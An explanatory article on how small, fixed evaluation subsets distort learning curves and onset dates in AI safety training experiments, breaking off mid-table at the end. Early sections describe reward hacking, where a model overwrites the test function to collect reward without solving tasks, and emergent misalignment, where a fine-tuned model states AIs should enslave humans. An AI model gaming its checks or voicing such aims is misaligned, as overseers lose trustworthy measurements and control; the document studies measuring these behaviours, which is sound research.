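# How small evaluation subsets distort learning curves in AI safety experiments

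## How researchers follow a behaviour during training

A language model is a large neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict text, then train it further for particular kinds of work. In fine-tuning, they supply example prompts with answers and adjust the weights so that similar answers become more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and training adjusts the weights so that higher-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. For mathematics and programming, the scoring procedure is often an ordinary program that compares a final number with the known solution or runs the model's code against tests.

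At each training step, the software takes one batch of examples or fresh outputs and updates the model's weights once. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned models on 5,400 code examples in batches of 128, so a whole run took 43 steps. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rollouts, which are complete outputs or episodes that it produces. A rollout may be a short answer to a sum or a long session of searching, editing files and running commands. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 coding runs totalling more than 75,000 steps and 19.3 million rollouts, or about 250 rollouts per step.

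A training run involves random choices at several points, so repeating the same recipe produces a different model. A seed is the number that fixes these choices. In the fine-tuning runs of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed set the starting values of some newly added weights and the order of the training data, while everything else stayed the same. Running a recipe with several seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance.

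To see how a behaviour develops, researchers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They score each checkpoint on a set of test items and plot the scores against training steps to get a learning curve. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small grid worlds, the software froze and saved the weights every 10,000 interactions, and the agent played once on each of 32 maps. This gave 21 points per run, including one from before training. Each point is the success rate over 32 attempts, so the curve can only move in multiples of about 3 percentage points.

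### Reward hacking and emergent misalignment

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gave a model programming problems from LeetCode. The model's code earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. The experiment also let that code overwrite `run_tests()`, the function that did the testing, as a careless permission setting might. The model could then collect the full reward without solving the problem, by submitting its own version of `run_tests()` that printed a line of text and checked nothing. The hack rate is the share of rollouts that contain such a trick.

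Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks...*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For instance, the fine-tuned model stated that AIs should enslave humans.

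Reward hacking and broader misalignment may be connected. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models in coding environments with known loopholes, then tested them for misalignment outside those environments. Most of the models learned to hack, but broader misalignment appeared inconsistently across models and tests.

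### Why the curve rests on a few dozen items

The full evaluation set contains every item the experimenters would use to score the model if they had unlimited resources. Resources are usually a constraint because the experimenters must repeat the evaluation at every checkpoint.

In a hypothetical reinforcement-learning run on agent tasks, the experimenters save 40 checkpoints and draw 4 rollouts per item at each. A rollout takes 90 seconds, and the hardware can run 16 at once. The 90-second figure is realistic because *Claw-Eval* (2026) lists between 53 and 204 seconds per task attempt for seven models.

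| | 32 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per checkpoint | 128 | 2,000 |
| Rollouts over the whole run | 5,120 | 80,000 |
| Rollout time, added up | 128 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Waiting time per checkpoint | 12 minutes | about 3 hours |
| Waiting time over the whole run | 8 hours | 125 hours |

If training pauses for each evaluation, the larger set adds more than five days to the run. With five seeds, it adds 26 days, compared with less than two days for the smaller set.

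The financial cost grows the same way. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, cost $715 to $935 for three leading commercial models in June 2026. Forty passes, with one attempt per issue, would cost $28,600 to $37,400. A team that trains its own model pays for processor time instead of a vendor's prices, but forty passes still cost it forty times as much as one.

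The time needed to generate answers is a weaker reason to use a small question set when the answers are short. If a rollout in the invented run took 3 seconds instead of 90, all 80,000 would finish in a little over four hours, excluding grading. Small question sets in chat-style tests therefore need another justification.

When the full evaluation set is too large to score repeatedly during training, experimenters score a small part of it, called a monitoring subset. Many draw this subset once and reuse it at every checkpoint, in which case it is a fixed subset. Evaluations of a few dozen items are also common well outside safety research. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, followed a search agent on about 36 questions per dataset. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) tests agents that build up a library of skills, using the same 30 test episodes per benchmark for every method and at every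 point in training. Experimenters can also save the checkpoints and score them on more items after training ends.

### What a curve is used to support

Researchers draw three kinds of conclusion from a learning curve, and a small subset can be adequate for one and useless for another.

A level claim states how high a rate is, such as "the agent answers two thirds of trivia questions correctly" or "the model hacks in 5% of rollouts".

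A ranking claim states which of two checkpoints or methods is better. It can be right even when the scores are wrong, since a subset that is too easy may raise both scores equally. But neighbouring checkpoints are often too similar to rank usefully. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that over the last 30 checkpoints of a model with a billion weights, accuracy on one science benchmark ranged over 1.7 percentage points. The highest score among those 30 is therefore partly a fluctuation. Verma accepts a 36-question test for a "rough pulse" of a run but not for choosing a checkpoint.

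To say when a behaviour began, researchers need a rule as well as a measurement. Deng and colleagues define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hack. *Memory or a Clock?* uses a more cautious rule for when an agent acquires a task. Two consecutive evaluations must show at least 75% success, and both must be at least 20 percentage points above the agent's starting score and the score of random play. The paper dates acquisition to the second evaluation. Requiring two evaluations prevents a single lucky result from triggering the rule, but it also makes the recorded date later.

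When a behaviour appears to start also depends on how it is defined. In the `run_tests()` experiment, the model tried to rewrite the tests in a large fraction of rollouts within the first ten steps, but the rewrites failed and it turned to honest attempts. After about step 25 it returned to rewriting the tests, this time successfully, and this behaviour dominated the rest of training. The hacking therefore dates to the start of the run if attempts are counted and to step 25 or later if only successes are, and neither measurement is wrong.

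For safety work, the claim about when a behaviour begins often matters most, because it informs several decisions, including when to stop training. Betley and colleagues scored checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every 10 steps, with five seeds. Models trained on insecure code and on secure code began to diverge on the misalignment measures after about 40 steps, while their performance on the coding task had separated earlier and kept improving. They concluded that simple early stopping was not a promising remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein, working with other models, came to the opposite conclusion. In their runs, misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly mastered the coding task, and stopping before it appeared preserved on average 93% of what the model had learned. Both groups saw task learning come first, but they disagree about whether the gap before misalignment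 is long enough to use, which depends on when each change begins.

The date also affects which cause a developer suspects. Suppose a developer adds harder problems to a run at step 60, and the measured hack rate passes the threshold at step 65. The developer would have some reason to suspect the new problems, since Deng and colleagues found that moving from easy to hard problems made hacking worse. But if a larger evaluation placed the crossing at step 45, the new problems could not have caused it. Similarly, a detector that fired at step 50 would have given fifteen steps of warning if the crossing was at step 65, but would have been five steps late if it was at step 45.

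### Where the errors come from

Four things can separate a point on the curve from the quantity that the experimenters want to know.

The choice of test questions affects the score because some questions bring out a behaviour more readily than others. A different set of the same size would have given a different score. A set can be misleading by chance, and deliberate selection can make it much more so. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study of emergent misalignment found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the figure was 6%.

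Random sampling of outputs is another source of error. A language model normally picks its words at random from likely continuations, so the same checkpoint can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. Experimenters can measure this error directly. *Memory or a Clock?* replayed every saved checkpoint three more times on the same maps with unchanged weights, so any change in the score came from randomness in play.

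Repeating runs on the same items does not reveal the error from the choice of items. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports three runs of one model whose scores had a standard deviation below half a point on every task measured. It warns against reading that as the uncertainty of the score, because the items never changed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same objection to learning curves. A curve reuses its questions at every checkpoint, so even a very smooth one may be far from the rate that other questions would have given. For claims that rank models, Wang adds that when two similar models answer the same questions, the error from the choice of items largely cancels in the difference between their scores, and random sampling of outputs is usually the larger problem.

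The grader is the program or second language model that decides what each output counts as. A test suite can settle whether code runs, but it is harder to settle whether an answer is "misaligned". Schreiber and Goldstein had two language models score the same 100 outputs and found only moderate agreement (0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give). Their main grader gave identical scores 94% of the time when it repeated the grading, so a grader can be consistent without being right. Golechha and colleagues found that the misalignment tests they had adopted from earlier work sometimes counted gibberish, confusion or academic discussion as misaligned, and they corrected the grading. Such mistakes could distort a curve's shape as well as its height, because measured misalignment will rise if training makes a model produce more gibberish.

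Finally, training runs differ from one another. Golechha and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with two random seeds, and the two runs scored 65% and 39% on one of their misalignment tests. Adding test items cannot remove this difference, because the models themselves differ. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the sampling error with 1,000 items was about 3.4 percentage points either way, and the variation between runs was roughly twice that. A monitoring subset of a few dozen items has a sampling error several times larger, which may well exceed the differences between runs.

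An artifact is a pattern that comes from the measurement and not from the model, and the evidence for artifacts is stronger in some published cases than in others. The best evidence is a second measurement of the same model with more items or more samples. In Verma, for example, the search agent's best scores fell when it was tested on 500 questions per dataset instead of about 36. In other cases, a small or selected question set is only grounds for suspicion. The disagreement over early stopping is one of these cases for now. The two onset dates come from different models, questions and graders, so the later one does not show that the earlier one was an artifact.

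## What a small fixed subset does to a curve

Suppose a team estimates the hack rate on its full set of 500 evaluation tasks by scoring the same 32 tasks at every checkpoint. Sampling theory gives the size of two errors in the resulting curve, one from the choice of tasks and one from randomness in the model's outputs. The calculations below assume a perfect grader and a single training run, so the errors in real curves will usually be larger.

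### Splitting the error in two

Let pᵢ(t) be the probability that the model hacks task i in a single rollout at training step t. The full evaluation set has N tasks, and its hack rate P(t) is the average of all N probabilities. The monitoring subset has n tasks, and its hack rate Q(t) is the average over those n tasks alone. The team can observe neither rate directly. It draws k rollouts per task, counts the hacks and divides by n × k, which gives a measured rate R(t). The error in the measured rate is a sum of two parts:

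R(t) − P(t) = [Q(t) − P(t)] + [R(t) − Q(t)]

The subset offset, Q(t) − P(t), is how much easier or harder the chosen tasks are to hack than the full set. The sampling noise, R(t) − Q(t), comes from chance in the rollouts.

Sampling noise averages zero whatever the subset. Its variance (the average squared error) is

(average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the subset) / (n × k)

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is the typical size of the error. If each of 32 tasks has a 5% hack probability and the team draws one rollout per task, the standard deviation is 3.9 percentage points. Drawing four rollouts per task halves it to 1.9 points, and drawing enough of them would bring it as close to zero as the team needs.

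The offset behaves differently. Imagine drawing n tasks at random from the full set, without repeats, over and over. The offset averages zero over all these draws, and its variance is

(1 − n/N) × V / n

where V is the between-item variance: the sum of the squared differences between each task's hack probability and P(t), divided by N − 1. The factor (1 − n/N) reflects the fact that a subset containing every task would have no offset at all. For 32 tasks out of 500 it is 0.936, which reduces the standard deviation by only 3%. The number of rollouts, k, does not appear in the formula, so drawing more of them leaves the offset as it was.

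The offset averages zero across many random draws of the subset. A team that draws one subset and keeps it has a single offset, which biases its curve. If some tasks are easier to hack throughout training, that offset keeps the same sign from checkpoint to checkpoint. Extra rollouts make the curve smoother, but it converges to Q(t) instead of P(t).

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, derive the same variance for models scored on part of a benchmark, and they also work out what happens when many models share one subset. Each model then has its own error, and the average error across m models has a standard deviation of

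c × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Here c² is the finite-set factor (N − n)/(n(N − 1)), σ is the spread of one model's scores across items, and ρ is the average correlation between models' item scores. As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m disappears but ρ remains, so evaluating more models cannot average away the shared error. The paper attributes the correlation to similar designs and overlapping training data, which apply even more strongly to checkpoints of a single run. With 32 items out of 500 and scores near 50%, one checkpoint has an error of about 8.6 points. If the correlation is 0.5, the average of 40 checkpoints still has an error of 6.1 points, compared with 1.4 if the errors were independent.

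Ling and colleagues also measured how far scores on random subsets were from full-benchmark scores. With 5% of the items, the mean absolute error was 4.6 points across 44 text benchmarks and 8.2 points across 10 agent benchmarks. With 10%, the errors were 3.2 and 5.5 points. Part of the gap between text and agent benchmarks may be due to size, since agent benchmarks are often small and 5% of a small benchmark is very few tasks. Most random subsets came close to the full score, but a few missed it by a lot. A team that uses only one subset can't tell from the curve whether its subset is one of those few.

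An offset moves the onset date less when the curve is rising steeply. If all tasks change together, the date shifts by roughly the offset divided by the slope. A 5-point offset moves the date by 10 training steps on a curve that rises half a point per step, but by only one step on a curve that rises 5 points per step. So a small subset can date an abrupt change accurately even when its scores are too high or too low.

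Statisticians had long used this kind of calculation for surveys and experiments when *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set it out for language models. The paper likewise divides the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of answers. Its formulas treat the questions as a sample from an infinite, unseen pool, so they contain no factor of (1 − n/N). Its error bar therefore covers the distance to the score on all questions of that kind, while the formula above covers only the distance to the score on the full set of 500 tasks. The two are nearly equal with 32 tasks, but with 250 tasks the finite-set standard deviation is 29% smaller.

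### When the model hacks some tasks early

An example with no sampling noise shows the effect of the offset alone. Suppose 50 of the 500 tasks contain a simple loophole. The model discovers it at step 20 and learns to hack the other 450 tasks at step 60. Each task switches from never hacked to always hacked. The true hack rate is then 0% until step 20, 10% from step 20 to step 60, and 100% afterwards.

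A random subset of 32 tasks contains 3.2 of the early tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. That is an error of 5.1 percentage points in the measured rate. The chance of drawing none of them is

(450/500) × (449/499) × … × (419/469) = 3.1%

The other possibilities follow from the same kind of product.

| Early tasks in the subset | Measured hack rate, steps 20 to 60 | Share of random subsets |
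|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% |
| 1 | 3% | 12% |
| 2 | 6% | 21% |
| 3 | 9% | 24% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 19% |
| 5 | 16% | 12% |
| 6 or more | 19% or more | 9% |

All of these curves are flat between steps 20 and 60. If the team defines onset as the first checkpoint with a hack rate above 5%, onset is at step 20 on the full set but at step 60 on the 15% of subsets with one early task or none. If the team instead requires a rate of at least 10%, which the full set only just reaches, 60% of subsets give the later onset.

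Smaller groups of tasks are easier to miss. If only 10 tasks have the early loophole, the true rate on the plateau is 2%, and a subset of 32 has a 51% chance of containing none of them. In the remaining subsets, the measured rate is at least 3%, or one task in 32. Taking a set number of tasks from each group would reduce this error, but the team would have to know about the loophole beforehand.

The subset's own error bar may not help either, because experimenters usually estimate V from the tasks they have scored. If the subset has no early tasks, its scores show no variation between tasks, so the estimated error is zero even though the curve has missed the event.

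### Keeping the same tasks or drawing new ones

Redrawing the subset at each checkpoint replaces the persistent offset with a new one each time. Statisticians who run repeated surveys also have to decide whether to interview the same people each time. Cantwell's *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys* describes rotation, in which part of the sample changes between rounds, as a compromise between complete overlap and independent samples. Complete overlap reduces the variance of estimated changes but increases the burden on respondents.

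For a learning curve, the choice affects how accurately the team can measure a change between two checkpoints. Let V₁ and V₂ be the between-item variances at the two checkpoints, and let C be the covariance between the tasks' hack probabilities at the two times. C is large and positive when the tasks that are easy to hack at one checkpoint are also easy at the other. The choice of tasks contributes the following variance to the measured change:

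Fixed subset: (1 − n/N) × (V₁ + V₂ − 2C) / n

Redrawn subset: (1 − n/N) × (V₁ + V₂) / n

Sampling noise adds further error in both cases. If every task's hack probability rises by the same amount, V₁, V₂ and C are all equal, and the error from a fixed subset is zero. Miller calls this reduction "free" because experimenters only have to compare scores question by question instead of comparing two averages.

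The cancellation fails when tasks change at different times. In the 500-task example, every task has a hack probability of zero before step 20, so V₁ and C are both zero and the two formulas give the same result. A fixed subset therefore measures the jump at step 20 no more accurately than a redrawn one. It helps on the plateau, where the fixed curve is exactly flat and the redrawn curve varies with a standard deviation of 5.1 points.

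That movement averages out over time. Across ten checkpoints on the plateau, the mean of the redrawn curve has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 5.1 for the fixed curve. Redrawing also covers more tasks, so the chance of missing the group of 10 falls from 51% with one draw to under 4% with five. But averaging works only while the true rate stays constant, so it helps least around an onset.

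Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, demonstrated this instability on saved agents. ProcGen is a collection of video games with computer-generated levels, and the software picks a different set of levels at each evaluation unless the experimenter supplies a seed. Keshari compared two network designs on unfamiliar levels of the game Heist, scoring the same agents on three draws of levels with 128 episodes per agent in each. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the designs were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across the draws. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so a researcher could have reported a significant difference or none for the same agents, depending on the draw. The agents also chose their actions partly at random, so the levels may not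 account for all of the variation. To address the instability, Keshari fixed the seed of every draw and averaged each agent's score over all three.

Researchers also reuse fixed samples for other random measurements. Ky (2026), in *Loss-Parameterized Fisher Width Along Learning Trajectories*, estimates a geometric property of small models from 1,200 random vectors and uses the same vectors at every checkpoint, so that differences between checkpoints don't come from changing the vectors. Any error specific to those vectors remains in every point, as it does with a fixed subset of tasks.

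Even on identical tasks, a 32-item evaluation can detect only large changes. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that an evaluation will detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false positive. The table applies this formula to 32 items whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Rollouts per item | Item correlation of 0.5 | Item correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
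| 1 | 32 points | 29 points |
| 4 | 20 points | 16 points |
| Unlimited | 14 points | 6 points |

These figures correct a slip in Miller's example, which assumes the same spread of difficulty and a correlation of 0.5. The example gives the variance of the difference as 1/9, but those assumptions give 1/12. Detecting a 3-point difference when answers have no randomness therefore takes 727 questions instead of the published 969.

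Extra rollouts help much more when the correlation is high, because most of the remaining error is then sampling noise. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are probably closer to the right-hand column, at least while no group of tasks is changing faster than the rest.

A test that cannot detect small differences may still be good enough for choosing a checkpoint. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, took 60 completed fine-tuning runs in mathematics and picked a checkpoint from each by its accuracy on held-out examples. Using 32 examples instead of 305 to 313 lowered accuracy on separate test questions by 0.32 percentage points. In a follow-up on common-sense questions, using 32 instead of 1,024 lowered it by 0.87 points. The losses were small partly because the checkpoints differed little. In the larger collection of 75 runs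 from which the 60 came, the best and worst checkpoints of a typical run were only 3.5 points apart. Confusing two similar checkpoints does little harm when the goal is a good model, but it can badly distort an estimate of when an onset occurs.

### Why 128 rollouts may be worth only 32

Four rollouts on each of 32 tasks produce 128 results, but these carry less information about the full set than one rollout on each of 128 tasks, because results from the same task tend to agree. The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term "design effect" in 1965 for the factor by which a sampling scheme inflates the variance, compared with a simple random sample of the same size.

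The factor for repeated rollouts follows from the two variances above. To keep the algebra short, assume that the full set is much larger than the subset. Let B be the between-item variance and W the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the variance of a single rollout on a known task. With n tasks and k rollouts each, the measured rate has a variance of B/n + W/(nk). If all nk rollouts came from different tasks, the variance would be (B + W)/(nk). Dividing one by the other gives

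design effect = (kB + W) / (B + W) = 1 + (k − 1) × r

where r = B/(B + W) is the within-item correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. The table shows its effect on 32 tasks with four rollouts each.

| Situation | r | Design effect | Equivalent independent rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks have the same hack probability | 0 | 1 | 128 |
| Probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 64 |
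| Each task always or never hacked | 1 | 4 | 32 |

If success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, even unlimited rollouts on 32 tasks would give only as much precision as 96 independent rollouts. In Miller's calculation for the same case, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, sampling four cuts it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

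Treating all 128 results as independent makes the error bar too narrow, by a factor of 1.4 in the middle row and 2 in the bottom row. The design effect applies only to claims about the full set. If the question is whether the hack rate on these 32 tasks has changed, all 128 rollouts count in full, because only the sampling noise matters.

Tasks can also resemble one another. For reading tests with several questions about each passage, Miller calculates clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within a passage. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44, so the questions gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Coding tasks that share a flawed test program could behave like questions about one passage, because a model that finds the flaw can hack them all. A 32-task subset made up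 of eight such families of four may give little more information about hacking than eight independent tasks.

Later work has mostly extended these methods or turned them into tools. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired comparison from two models to any number tested on the same questions, which suits a series of checkpoints. *evalci* (2026) is a software library that calculates paired and clustered errors from item-level results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests a model on several paraphrases of each question. It estimates uncertainty by recalculating the result on random resamples of the questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together because they are not independent. A team with several rollouts per task can do the same by resampling whole tasks.

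### A false onset from luck alone

Sampling noise can produce an apparent onset even when the model has not changed. Suppose each of the 500 tasks has a 5% hack probability throughout training. All subsets then have the same true rate, so the offset is zero. The team scores 32 tasks with one rollout each and defines onset as the first checkpoint with a hack rate above 10%. Crossing that threshold takes at least 4 hacks, since 3 out of 32 is 9.4%.

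The expected number of hacks is 1.6. If trials are independent, the binomial distribution gives probabilities of 19.4%, 32.6%, 26.6% and 14.0% for 0, 1, 2 and 3 hacks, which leaves 7.4% for the 4 or more needed to cross the threshold. A single checkpoint is therefore unlikely to cross it, but the run has 40 checkpoints, and the chance that none crosses is 0.926 to the power of 40, or 4.7%. About 95% of such runs will show a false onset, and in half of them it appears by about the ninth checkpoint. The full set would need 51 hacks to cross the threshold where 25 are expected, which would practically never happen.

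The risk depends heavily on how far the true rate is from the threshold.

| Constant true hack rate | A given checkpoint is above 10% | At least one of 40 is above 10% | Two in a row are above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 1% | Almost never |
| 2% | 0.4% | 14% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 7% | 95% | 18% |

A small evaluation can make reliable threshold decisions when most true rates are far from the threshold. *CHART* (2026) trains search agents with 33 harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. It stops training with a harness once a rate measured on 50 items for that harness passes a threshold. At each of two checkpoints, a larger evaluation with 150 questions per harness led to the same decision for 32 of the 33. The exception was the same harness both times, with 90% on the small evaluation and 78% on the large one. *CHART* attributes this to real fluctuation in the rate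 between training steps. Whatever the cause, the mistake would only have ended training with one harness slightly early.

Measured noise on tests of this size is at least as large as the binomial calculation suggests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds on mathematics tests, including one of 30 questions and one of 40. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs of the same model. Independent answers to 30 questions cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so something besides independent sampling must contribute to the highest values, unless the reported figure refers to the full spread of scores. The paper recommends averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

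The assumption that all tasks are equally easy to hack matters too. A constant 5% hack rate could also arise if the model always hacked 25 of the 500 tasks and never hacked the rest. The risk of a false onset then depends heavily on whether the subset is fixed or redrawn. The table gives the share of 40-checkpoint runs with a false onset.

| Source of the 5% rate | Onset rule | Fixed subset | Redrawn subset |
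|---|---|---|---|
| Every task hacked in 5% of rollouts | One crossing | 95% | 95% |
| Every task hacked in 5% of rollouts | Two crossings in a row | 18% | 18% |
| 25 tasks always hacked, 475 never | One crossing | 7% | 94% |
| 25 tasks always hacked, 475 never | Two crossings in a row | 7% | 15% |

With 25 permanently hacked tasks, about 7% of fixed subsets contain four or more of them. The curves from those subsets are above 10% at every checkpoint, and the other 93% never are. A false crossing at the start of a run is easier to recognise than one in the middle, because a true onset should follow a period with little hacking. Real tasks probably fall between these extremes, with some easier to hack than others but few entirely predictable.

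### Fewer false alarms, later detection

If every task has the same 5% probability of a hack, requiring two crossings in a row reduces the share of runs with a false onset from 95% to 18%. Smoothing the curve by averaging each checkpoint with the four before it would reduce that share to under 7%. Each point then uses 160 rollouts, so a false crossing requires at least 17 hacks when 8 are expected.

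Both methods delay detection. Suppose the true rate jumps from 5% to 15%. If the team relies on a single crossing, it detects the change after 1.4 checkpoints on average, counting the first one at the new rate. If it requires two crossings in a row, detection takes 3.3 checkpoints on average. The five-checkpoint average has expected values of 7%, 9% and 11% at the first three checkpoints after the change, so it typically crosses at the third. If evaluations are 10 steps apart, each method adds about 15 to 20 steps. The added delay is shorter for larger jumps. If the true rate jumped to 100%, the smoothed curve would cross immediately, and the two-crossing rule would add one checkpoint.

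A team analysing a finished run can avoid part of the delay. It can require two crossings to confirm the onset but date the onset to the earlier one, whereas the rule in *Memory or a Clock?* uses the later one. It can also average each checkpoint with its neighbours on both sides, although a five-checkpoint average begins to rise two checkpoints before the real change. Averaging also mixes results from several versions of the model. Keshari examined the published code of twelve ProcGen projects and found that six report test scores as running averages taken during training, which don't describe any single checkpoint.

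Averaging is more useful for comparing two runs. Wang analysed two training curves on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, where one run appeared better throughout. A question-by-question comparison gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. This blurred the timing of changes in the curves, which did not matter for the comparison.

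Neither confirmation nor smoothing corrects the offset of a fixed subset. In the table above, the fixed subset with 25 permanently hacked tasks has the same 7% risk under both onset rules, because a subset with too many of those tasks crosses the threshold at every checkpoint. The team needs more tasks or different ones to reduce that error.

The noise is harder to control if the team wants an onset date for each task, because each date then depends only on that task's rollouts. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar issue using 1,023 mathematics problems, classing a problem as hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. Two evaluations of the same checkpoint, each with 32 rollouts per problem, produced lists of hard problems with an overlap of 0.80, where 1 means identical lists. Lists from separately trained models had an overlap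 of 0.75, so repeating the evaluation on an unchanged model reproduced about 81% of the disagreement that had seemed to come from training. With 8 to 16 rollouts per problem, the overlap was only 0.63 to 0.73, and the paper projects that reaching 0.90 would take 242 rollouts per problem.

Chakma and colleagues also found that combining yes-or-no verdicts can change what an experiment measures. An earlier study had discarded a problem if any one of five training runs had never solved it. Applied to the same 292 candidate problems, this rule left 74. Discarding a problem only if all five runs had failed left 228, while filtering by a single run left between 145 and 150. They point out that pooling all the rollouts into one estimate avoids this difficulty, because the estimate's error shrinks as rollouts are added. The same reasoning favours smoothing a curve rather than requiring it to cross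 a threshold at many checkpoints in a row. Averaging over more checkpoints still estimates a hack rate, whereas requiring more consecutive crossings, such as five, increasingly selects for rates far above the stated threshold.

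## Choosing checkpoints on a few dozen questions: a failure and a success

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes how keeping the checkpoint with the highest score went wrong for the search agent mentioned earlier. The agent, a model with 4 billion weights, answered questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. Verma trained five versions, v1 to v5, which differed in how the training kept the model's outputs varied. During training, checkpoints answered about 36 questions from each of several public question sets. This is one practitioner's record, and some of its numbers conflict, but it includes a second, much larger measurement of the chosen checkpoint.

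### A fall of 11 points

The best small-set scores came from v5 at step 750.

| Question set | About 36 questions | 500 questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 66.7% | 55.6% | 11.1 points |
| Natural Questions (real web queries) | 41.7% | 35.0% | 6.7 points |

The first score was slightly above the 65.6% published for an agent with 7 billion weights, but the 500-question score was below the 58.7% published for one with 3 billion weights. Verma reports that neighbouring checkpoints also changed rank on the larger evaluation, but that v5 remained the best of the five versions.

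A fall of this size is ordinary for a single score from 36 questions. If the agent's true accuracy is 55.6%, the standard error is 8.3 points. The score of 66.7% means 24 correct answers instead of the expected 20, and the agent would get 24 or more about 12% of the time. For Natural Questions, the score means 15 correct answers instead of the expected 12.6, and the agent would get 15 or more about 25% of the time.

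Smaller claims in the book have the same problem. Between steps 500 and 750, the agent gained 5.6 points on TriviaQA and 8.4 on Natural Questions, which Verma takes as a sign that a gradual narrowing of its outputs was helping. On 36 questions, these gains are two and three more correct answers. Even if no answer went from right to wrong, the p-values would be 0.5 and 0.25.

Subtracting the gains gives step-500 scores of 61.1% and 33.3%, which are exactly 22 and 12 correct answers out of 36. Both scores also appear in the book's "standardized" comparison with published agents, so that comparison probably uses the small evaluation too. If so, the 2.4-point lead of the book's agent over the 3-billion-weight agent on TriviaQA would be less than one question.

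### Picking the luckiest checkpoint

Verma made step 750 the headline result because its scores were high, but the calculation above treats it as if it had been chosen before any scores were seen. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even when each score is equally likely to be too high or too low, because the top score is usually due to luck as well as ability.

If all the checkpoints are equally good, this bias equals the standard deviation of the noise multiplied by the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per checkpoint. That expected maximum is 1.16 for 5 checkpoints, 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20. The table uses a true accuracy of 55.6%. For the fixed subsets, it assumes that a third of the variance lies between questions, as it does when difficulty is spread evenly. That third affects every checkpoint equally, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest.

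| Checkpoints compared | 36 new questions each time | The same 36 questions | The same 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6 points too high | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 12.7 | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 12.6 | 3.4 |

So if Verma had compared ten equally good checkpoints on the same 36 questions, we would expect a fall of about 10 points. The shared offset of the 36 questions could make that fall about 5 points larger or smaller.

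This may not have harmed the agent itself. When checkpoints are close in quality, choosing the wrong one makes little difference, as Chang and colleagues found in their fine-tuning runs. But it distorted the reported score and the comparisons based on it.

The ranking of the five versions probably held up because the versions differed from each other far more than neighbouring checkpoints did. In v1, the outputs lost their variety and learning stalled, while another version began producing incoherent text. A comparison of versions can also pool several question sets, and six sets of 36 questions would reduce the typical error to about 3 points.

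### How much of a peak is luck

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BiGym 2.0*, measured the gap between peak and typical scores for a simulated humanoid robot that does household tasks. Their training methods included ACT and Diffusion Policy, which imitate human demonstrations, and CQN-AS and DEAS, which combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning. They ran each method three times per task and tested about 20 checkpoints per run on 100 episodes each. Their main result is the average score of the last five checkpoints, a choice they could make before seeing any scores.

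The table gives averages over nine tasks, with gaps calculated before rounding. The last column leaves out one task, closing a dishwasher.

| Method | Peak checkpoint | Mean of last five | Gap | Gap on the other eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
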